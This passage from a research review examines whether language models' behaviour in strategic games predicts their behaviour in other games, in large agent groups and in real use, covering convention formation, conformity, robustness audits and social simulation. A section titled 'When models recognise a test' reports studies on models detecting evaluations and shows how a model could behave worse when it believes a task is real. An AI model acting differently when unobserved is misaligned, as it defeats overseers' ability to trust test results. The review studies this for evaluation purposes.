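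League and Dawson expect to need a few hundred runs. With 400 runs, 100 for each version, the estimated effects of goals and lists would each have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The estimate of their combined effect would have a standard error of up to 10 points, so the experiment could detect that effect only if it were large.

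Comparing listed and free moves needs particular care because a program can give each listed move a fixed effect, but a judge has to decide what a freely written move does. If the judge treats vague threats as mild, free moves will appear to reduce escalation even if the players are just as aggressive. One solution is for judges to rate every move on the same scale without knowing which version of the game it came from.

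If escalation were common in all four versions, the experiment still couldn't distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, since both attribute escalation to how the model was made. Distinguishing the two explanations would require models that learned from different texts but had the same later training, or models that learned from the same texts but had different later training. Repeating the four versions with several models would be easier and would show whether a given goal makes all of them escalate or only some. League and Dawson plan to test other models only in a later study, so a clear result from the first experiment would apply to one model in one story.

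## Whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour in larger groups and real use

Researchers have good evidence on whether a model's behaviour in one game predicts what it will do in another game or in a larger group, but very little on whether it predicts what the model will do in a real task.

### From one game to another

Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, set out to forecast behaviour as well as describe it. They collected more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game scenarios. Their forecasting method needs a model's choices in only 5 to 10 scenarios before it predicts the model's behaviour in others. They scored the forecasts with R², which compares a forecast's errors with those from always guessing the average:

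R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

On behaviour held back from the method, the forecasts scored 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best, where a perfect forecast scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. At 0.51, the typical error is about 70% (√0.49) of the error from guessing the average. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the forecast would typically miss by about 21 points. That is accurate enough to flag a model that needs closer testing, but not to predict what it will do in a particular game.

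Forecasts can also fail when the opponent changes. Za and colleagues found that models, which sometimes seem to treat copies of themselves specially, cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own. The payoffs may explain why. Consider a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the opponent makes the same choice as the player with probability q, the expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, provided the player treats its own choice as evidence about the opponent's. A player who considers only what its choice can cause would defect at any q.

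A test against strangers may underestimate how much a model will cooperate with copies of itself, or with anyone it believes thinks the way it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to information about how similar another player is to them, so this response has to be measured for each model. The effect of instructions also has to be measured for each model, because Za and colleagues found that identical advice to be rational had opposite effects on different models.

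Skill seems to carry over between games more reliably than disposition does. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 50 two-player betting games with hidden cards, so no model could have memorised them. Twelve models played 40,412 matches, and the researchers used the results to predict how strong the models would be in ten newly generated games before anyone played them. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. For ten generated games without betting, the correlation was 0.83.

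The figures are this high partly because the models differed so much. The best model finished about three chips a game ahead of the worst, but the top four were within 0.09 chips of each other and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. The ranking separates strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't show which of the leaders would do best in a new game. These games were also zero-sum, so they give no evidence about whether a model will cooperate when both sides would benefit.

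### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together can come to depend on each other's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to expose this. Agents could train without limit in a simulated world, called a substrate. The test then put them in the same world with a background population of agents they had not encountered in training.

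Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to one facing a company that makes self-driving cars, which doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In "visitor" tests, the agents being tested are outnumbered and may need to fit in with existing customs. In "resident" tests, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. In a third kind of test, every player is a copy of the same agent.

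The tests showed weaknesses that were not visible in training scores. In two coordination games, agents trained to maximise the whole group's score did about as well among themselves as agents trained for their own score, but they scored close to random with strangers. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. Yet in a game where players had to clean a shared river, only agents trained for the group's score did significantly better than random. In a chemistry game, one type of agent scored well with its training partners but badly with copies of itself, because each agent had learned only part of the job.

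The Concordia contest, held for the NeurIPS conference in 2024, applied the same approach to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used Google's small Gemma 2 model, so the teams competed only on the code around it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored them on scenarios and partners the teams hadn't seen.

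The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. The labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in expected scores.

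Several teams reported much higher scores in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that these teams had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. Harder partners may also have lowered the scores, since some final scenarios included uncooperative players and the best rival entries. The low scores are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but any model could score lower on hidden tests than on public ones.

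### From pairs to populations

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group settles on a shared name for something. In most runs, the group was 24 copies of one model. At each step, the program picked two at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and the prompt never mentioned a group.

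With all four models tested, the whole group settled on one convention, even when there were ten letters to choose from. Three of the four did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as the group has members. Groups settled on some letters far more often than others. This collective bias is another example of emergent behaviour, because it appeared even in groups whose members had shown no preference when tested alone.

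The researchers traced the bias step by step in Meta's Llama 3.1, using only the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, too close to half to count as a preference. After one interaction, it almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't, so it chose M about 49% of the time. A preference appeared in the third interaction. The table pairs each possible memory with its mirror image, in which Q and M swap places. A model with no preference between the letters would have the same figure in both columns.

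| First two interactions | Chose M next | Chose Q next in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Played M and met Q, then played Q and met M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Averaged over all eight memories, the model chose M 56.3% of the time. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row, where the agent has failed twice and has no successful letter to repeat. The preference then reinforces itself, because agents meet M more often, so they match on it more often and keep using it.

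Testing a model alone missed the bias because the model's memory was empty. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured the probabilities of a model's choices for every possible memory. Simulations that used only these probabilities agreed closely with groups of real language models. Researchers can therefore predict group behaviour from one model's responses if they test the situations the group will create. Measuring every possible memory is practical only in small games. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories in a game with two words and about ten billion in a game with ten.

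For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. Then

rate of change of xₖ = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

The first term counts agents whose memory changes from k to something else, and the sum counts agents whose memory changes to k. The equation has no random element, so the starting shares determine the outcome.

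Chance matters more in small groups, where a few early matches can settle the convention. When copies of GPT-4o chose between one pair of words, they settled on the favoured word in 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown and in all runs in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama agents tested alone preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so a test with two or three agents would have predicted the wrong result.

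Other experiments found that problems persist in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, agents followed the majority just as strongly or more so, while their own bias tended to shrink. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to adopt a bad opinion together.

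### How few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched only if there were enough of these committed agents. Experiments with people have put this tipping point at about 25% of the group, but for language models it ranged from 2% to 67%.

The 2% figure came from a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, so it amounts to a single agent. The 67% figure came from the older Llama 2. A letter that tended to win from a fresh start was also harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed agents. Comparisons between models are only rough, because Llama 3 had a larger group, a shorter memory and a different time limit from the others. Still, the figures vary too much to use the human figure of 25% as a safety margin for groups of AI agents.

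### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing what their training data contained about such games. They described the experiment to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the program dropped an agent's other options after a match, which made repeating the matched word trivial.

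In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that the strategy the models recommended, keeping the first successful word, assumed a single partner. If each pair had followed it, different pairs would have kept different words and the group would never have agreed. They added that the rule about dropping options treats every word alike, so it can't explain why some words win more often.

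The objection is strongest against the claim that agreement itself is a discovery, since models need only a familiar rule to agree. It doesn't explain the collective bias, because nothing in the literature on coordination games gives a reason to prefer M to Q after two failures, and different models preferred different words. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game as a better test. Generated games such as those in *GENSTRAT* partly do this, although a model can still apply general strategic knowledge to them.

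### From simulation to real use

Direct evidence about real use is scarce. In the closest comparison, Shadarevian and colleagues built three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation in addition to their betting games. Ten models played the new games, and their ranking in each resembled their ranking in the betting games, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and 0.95 for the six combined.

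The researchers tested whether differences in general ability explained the correlation by adjusting for each model's score on LMArena, a public ranking of models. The correlation was still 0.90, but with only ten models, the 95% range ran from 0.34 to 1.00. The market and the negotiation were also simulations that the same team built with the same software. Shadarevian and colleagues leave cooperative games, games with more than two players and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out work over many steps, to future research.

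Real tasks differ from these games in ways that could matter a great deal. A purchasing agent might have to work out its own options, deal with the same supplier for months and follow company rules that conflict with getting the lowest price. A model's rank in a market game is a measure of how well it pursues the goal it was given, but it is much weaker evidence of which rules the model would break to reach that goal.

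### When models recognise a test

Predicting real use from games also assumes that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined. It scored above 0.7 in every model, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. Earlier work described in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of a safety test.

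A classifier can find a distinction that the model never uses, and it may be relying partly on differences in style between the two sets of prompts. These results therefore don't show that models behave differently when tested, but researchers can't assume that they behave the same, particularly in games, where a payoff table and a request for a single letter look nothing like ordinary work.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks promises in a share d of its test games and recognises a share r of them as tests. Let a be its rate of broken promises when it recognises a test and b its rate when it doesn't. Then

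d = ra + (1 − r)b.

If a model breaks no promises in the games it recognises as tests, all the broken promises come from the games it takes for real. Its rate in those games could therefore be as high as the overall test rate divided by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. If the model breaks 2% of its promises in tests and recognises half of the tests, its rate in games it takes for real could be up to 4%. If it recognises 90% of them, the rate could be up to 20%, and at 98% it could be up to 100%. As with other systematic errors, running more games would not narrow the gap between the two rates.

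Researchers can measure the gap between behaviour in games and in real use by presenting the same decision once as a game and once as routine work, with the same incentives. Asking the model whether it noticed a test, or searching its written reasoning for mentions of one, could miss cases where it recognised the test but did not say so.

### The dispute over social simulation

Many researchers use groups of language models to stand in for people, for example to study how opinions spread online. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed this work and concluded that validation was its key weakness. Many studies checked only whether the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show operational validity, which means that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its purpose.

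Some researchers argue that language models may make the old problems of simulation worse. Critics could inspect the written rules of older simulations, but they can't do the same with a language model. Models also often exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that a simulation can get the outcome for the whole group wrong even when the conversations between individual agents are convincing.

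Realistic results can still depend heavily on how the prompt is formatted. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing only the format shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another leading model's rate by 1 point, so testing one model would not have shown how sensitive the other was.

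Defenders reply that simulations can be checked against data. Researchers have compared results from AgentSociety, a large simulation platform, with surveys such as the World Values Survey. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a social-network simulator that researchers tested against real social-media records, both on individual users' next steps and on overall patterns. It also cites work that varies prompts systematically and work that builds simulations around explicit causal models. But it agrees with the critics that validation methods are still at an early stage.

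Matching a published survey is fairly weak evidence, because the survey's results may be in the model's training data. Predicting what people will do in new games is a harder test. *General Social Agents* (2025) examines whether agents given strategic instructions predict people's choices in such games better than ordinary agents or equilibrium theory do.

Flint Ashery and colleagues have a different defence against the complaint about realism. They study how AI agents behave and don't use them as substitutes for people, so a group of language models doesn't need to resemble a human group. This defence doesn't answer the complaint about fragility, because a result that depends on bullet points is no more useful for predicting AI agents than for predicting people.

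### Checks that raise confidence

How thoroughly a simulation should be checked depends on the claim it is used to support. Ye and colleagues ask for modest checks if the simulation only suggests an idea, stronger ones if it is meant to explain why something happens, and the strongest if it will guide policy.

Researchers should first fix and record the exact model version and settings. Cooperation rates have changed by tens of percentage points from one model generation to the next, so a result for one version may not hold after an update. For this reason, Affonso designed his set of 38 games to be rerun on each new release.

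They should then vary the framing, including details that seem irrelevant, and report the whole range of results. An average over three formats would hide a 76-point gap between two of them. Varying the design, such as the length of memory or who meets whom, also helps, because a finding can hold across different wordings and still depend on one of these choices. The dispute over nuclear escalation has lasted partly because the studies changed several such things at once.

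Testing several model families guards against mistaking one company's habits for a general pattern, but a handful gives limited assurance. If a pattern holds in all n families tested, and those families are a random sample, the share of all families that break it could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence. This is 53% for four families and 35% for seven. Real samples are not random, since researchers tend to pick well-known models that may have learned from much of the same text.

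Researchers should keep some games and partners hidden until the end, as in the Concordia contest, so that nobody can adjust an agent or a forecasting method to fit them. They should also record their predictions before seeing the results, as Smith and colleagues did when they labelled the scenarios in advance, and as Shadarevian and colleagues did when they predicted the models' strength in the ten new games.

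The same method could test whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour in real use. A company that wants a model to negotiate with suppliers could first have it play a set of bargaining games, then record a forecast of how often it will go back on an agreed price. After a thousand real negotiations, the company could check whether the forecast was closer to the actual rate than the average for other models in the same job. If it was no closer, the games did not improve the company's prediction.
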